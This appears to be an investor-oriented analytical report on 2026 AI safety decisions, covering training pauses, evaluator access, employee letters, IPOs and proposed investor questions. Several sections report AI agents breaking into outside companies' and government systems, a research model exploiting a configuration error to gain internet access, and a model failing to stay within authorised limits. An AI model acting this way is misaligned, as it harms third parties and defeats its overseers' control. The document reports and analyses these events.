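Question 6 addresses this only partly, because testers can miss the signs. Question 4 helps more because it covers what the model did in ordinary use, when it had less reason to treat the situation as a test. Neither makes a clean result reliable, so a signature on question 2 is best understood as a promise that the company ran the test properly and reported what it found.

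Finally, companies may try to improve their answers instead of their safety. The easiest way to report fewer unauthorised actions is to monitor less. Suppose one developer monitors 90% of what its agents do and finds 45 unauthorised actions, while another monitors 10% and finds ten. The first looks worse, but if the monitored activity is typical of the rest, it had about 50 unauthorised actions in total and the second had about 100.

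Investors can reduce this problem by asking what share of the agents' activity the company monitors, and by treating a high count from a company that monitors closely as a better sign than a low count from one that doesn't. They could also change one or two questions each year so that companies can't prepare for all of them, and keep the rest the same so that the answers stay comparable. An outside evaluator could keep some test questions secret so that a developer can't train its model to pass them.

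## What has made AI developers change their safety conduct?

AI developers have changed their safety conduct mostly in response to their own accidents and test results. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training, testing or a planned release several times, usually after their models had broken into computer systems or misbehaved in internal tests. The public record contains no investor request for any of these decisions, though investors may have pressed the companies in private.

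The table lists six decisions. The first loosened Anthropic's rules, and the other five made the companies more cautious.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given | What had just happened | Who had publicly asked for it | Investor request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause if its safeguards are inadequate | A careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace | Anthropic had raised $30 billion | Nobody known | None known |
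| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training models meant for release | It needed safer research systems and better monitoring | Its agents had broken into another company, and its next model looked more dangerous than expected | Campaigners wanted a general pause | None known |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces a halt to external cybersecurity tests and a pause in riskier training | It needed to improve security and alignment | It had found break-ins by its own models | A congressman had asked for details, but not, as far as is known, for a halt | None known |
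| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators | Outsiders should be able to check their safety work | An Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest | Researchers wanted more independent reviews | None known before October |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | It needed stronger defences | A research model had gained internet access it wasn't meant to have | Campaigners and the researcher who resigned wanted a general pause | None known |
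| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | OpenAI's second pause had begun | Nobody known | None known |

Most of these reasons come from the companies, which would probably rather say they acted on their own judgement than under pressure. The timing of their decisions is also weak evidence, because from late July to late September there was an incident, a disclosure, a protest or an official letter about once a week, so almost any decision would have closely followed one. A more useful test is whether the company did what the supposed cause would have led it to do.

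### Accidents and internal tests

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. It then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts a model according to how well it performs tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this pause covered models intended for release and that the largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

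OpenAI then changed its conduct in ways that closely fit the accident. It isolated its research systems better, restricted their network access and extended its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity, and said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

A rule written in advance may have helped bring about the two-week pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the critical level until it could build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July break-in might already have reached that level. California's fines for breaking a framework are too small to explain the pause.

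Anthropic's decision in February shows how easily a company can remove such a rule. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The $30 billion funding round had closed less than two weeks earlier. The new investors stood to gain from faster development, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change, and competition is enough to explain it.

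One developer's accident can also make another check its own records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic then announced the halt to external cybersecurity tests. Investors hope that a precise question will make managers look for problems in this way, but Anthropic's managers looked because of a rival's embarrassing disclosure.

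After OpenAI's first round of repairs, one of its research models still managed to use a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI halted training again, had its own agents attack its defences, and repaired the weaknesses they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

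Transluce, an independent evaluation lab, added to the pressure that month by revealing that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. The Associated Press linked the second pause to the agents' activity on American government sites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026), while OpenAI attributed the pause to the research model. Both may have contributed to the decision.

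OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that an internal test alone can stop a product, because the model isn't known to have harmed anyone outside the company. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. But OpenAI had started to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell and gave up less by shelving the next one than it otherwise might have.

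None of this slowed development much. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that in the autumn METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping. Amodei compared Anthropic's approach to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200. He may be right that the company could go faster, but it publishes no figure that would let an outsider check. The accidents seem to have changed how carefully the companies contain their models more than how quickly they build new ones.

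### What employees asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and by the next day more than 1,200 had signed. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace.

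The letter probably didn't cause OpenAI's August pause, because it didn't ask any company to slow down. It also put little pressure on executives, since several of them signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* notes that Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development.

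Critics objected that China wouldn't slow down because American companies did, and that big developers might use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the executives who signed could just stop. Such executives usually answer that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and makes nobody safer. OpenAI's two pauses partly support Sinofsky, because they show that a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks without anyone else agreeing to, but they are weak evidence of whether it could stop for a year.

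Jacob Coxon's resignation probably had more effect. He had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 8 September he wrote publicly that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as an employee. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

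Coxon's protest may have affected the timing of Anthropic's promise of evaluators more than its content. The Los Angeles Times describes Amodei's essay as a response to Coxon, but Coxon wanted a pause, and the companies offered evaluators instead. Anthropic had also worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year, so it didn't have to come up with the idea in four days.

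Unlike most investors, employees see what happens inside the company. They are also harder to replace than shareholders, which gave OpenAI's staff great influence in the 2023 dispute over Altman.

### Whether the evaluators changed anything

Anthropic kept at least part of its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI is not known to have given outsiders the same access.

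METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know which conclusions they have to take METR's word for.

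Rosenbacke and colleagues compare these evaluators with bank supervisors, who also work closely with the institutions they examine. A bank doesn't choose how much to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to stop an activity. METR's team can inspect, warn and publish, but as far as anyone has disclosed, it can't stop a training run. Anthropic's promise has some substance because the company gave real access to people it can't easily silence, but it kept every decision for itself.

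### Governments, customers and rivals

In the clearest case of outsiders forcing a change, the US government restricted the models themselves. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use it. The headline of *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for its share offering. No pension fund has had that power over a developer. But the intervention didn't necessarily make the models safer, because the government was controlling who could use them and published few rules.

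Individual politicians have much less power. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins. He asked for the logs and for the number of times in the past year that a model used inside the company had acted outside its restricted environment. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said Anthropic had neither released the logs nor fully answered most of his questions.

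Investors could ask a question much like his about internal models, which is the closest thing in the record to a specific safety request. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold some of the logs, though it is harder to see how a count would help an attacker. Neither a single member of Congress nor a shareholder with a small stake can compel an answer.

Lawsuits came too late to explain the six decisions directly. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed risks and used inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected the suit in August, but no public evidence shows that they influenced the pause.

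Customers don't seem to have punished the companies much. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. It disclosed the break-ins that same quarter. Customers did not leave in large numbers, though some large ones may have demanded assurances in private, and revenue might have grown faster without the incidents.

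Competition has both weakened and strengthened developers' safety commitments. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because others might not stop. Seven months later, Anthropic made a promise about evaluators and Altman matched it within hours, perhaps because OpenAI didn't want to look less careful. A developer can improve its competitors' conduct by going first, at least when the step takes little money or effort. OpenAI told reporters that it had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, but no joint pause has followed.

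### Whether caution attracts investors

Investors could influence a company without asking for anything, if its executives expect caution to help sell shares. An Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times in September, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, reported the views of Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook. He said Anthropic and OpenAI's warnings seemed meant to win over investors before their share offerings and to prepare for the midterm elections. He also thought big developers were presenting themselves as the safest choice in order to keep smaller competitors out.

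Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent training pause and said safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

Rolfes's explanation is believable for speeches and essays, which require little sacrifice, but less convincing for the pauses. A company trying to impress buyers would be unlikely to reveal that its agents had escaped its control, and OpenAI had a specific security problem to fix each time. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would delay its own IPO until 2027, citing safety. He may have had other reasons, but the delay means OpenAI wasn't about to sell shares to the public when it stopped training.

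Caution may not always be good for an AI developer's share price. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Such warnings are routine, so this one doesn't show that investors dislike caution, but it suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought caution could hurt the company.

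The two offerings provide a rough test of whether the companies' caution was mainly for prospective shareholders. If it was, Anthropic should become less careful now that it has their money, and OpenAI should become more careful as 2027 approaches. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Anthropic listed less than a month ago, so there is nothing to measure yet.

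### What the public record can't show

Investors may have pressed for some of these decisions in private, and the table would not include a developer that quietly delayed a model because a shareholder asked. The accidents may also have changed developers' conduct partly because managers feared that another break-in would frighten investors.

Nobody is known to have sent these companies a precise public safety request before they acted, so their decisions are little evidence of whether such a request from investors would work. They show only that developers sometimes change their conduct without one.

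Levine's letter of 14 October is the earliest known public safety request from an investor after the summer's incidents, though others may have written earlier without attracting attention. Levine borrowed Amodei's argument, saying that a company that wanted AI to advance at a prudent pace should also be prudent about the timing of its IPO. The company's statements seem to have influenced Levine more than the letter influenced the company.

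New York City's pension funds had only about $7 million invested in Anthropic, or roughly 0.0005% of the company at its IPO price. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that the funds' index investments would increase this stake after the listing, whether or not the company did what Levine had asked.

Levine's letter probably did not lead Anthropic to give METR access, although Anthropic announced the access the day after the letter's date. Amodei had promised it a month earlier, and Anthropic could hardly have arranged offices, computers and publication rights for six people overnight.

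### Proposals to give investors a part

Rosenbacke and colleagues want asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds to put three questions to AI developers and to every company they own that uses AI:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for the decision to go ahead?
2. Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

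Under the proposal, each answer would have to include a named person, a date and a number. It would also have to describe a stop that someone had used or tested, or admit that no one had. Funds would publish a list of the companies that had answered and vote accordingly. Trustees would also find it hard to plead ignorance later, because they would have seen the risk named in public.

They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Suppose one model takes three months to build and four to check. If its successor also takes three months to build, it will be ready before the reviewers have finished checking the first. The paper calls this a warning sign, not a measure of safety, because a long review can still be a bad one.

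This is a good proposal for disclosure, and better than most of what investors now ask technology companies for. A developer could publish the two figures without revealing how its models work or agreeing to slow down. Three of the paper's authors disclose an interest in the idea, because they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

The paper's weak point is enforcement. It argues that a developer will have to respond if funds refuse to hold its shares, but Anthropic's IPO suggests otherwise, since other investors bought the shares. The paper accepts that contracts and voluntary steps won't bind unwilling companies and that lasting oversight needs legislation.

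The Korea Times opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) proposes using securities law instead, with rules for critical AI safety controls modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including independent audits. It argues that public listings could make investors a stronger source of support for these rules.

Such a rule could bind every listed developer, which no coalition of pension funds can do. But the SEC is now trying to reduce shareholders' role, so it seems unlikely to adopt one soon. Auditors would also need standards to audit against. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that no universal standards exist for testing whether AI systems are safe.
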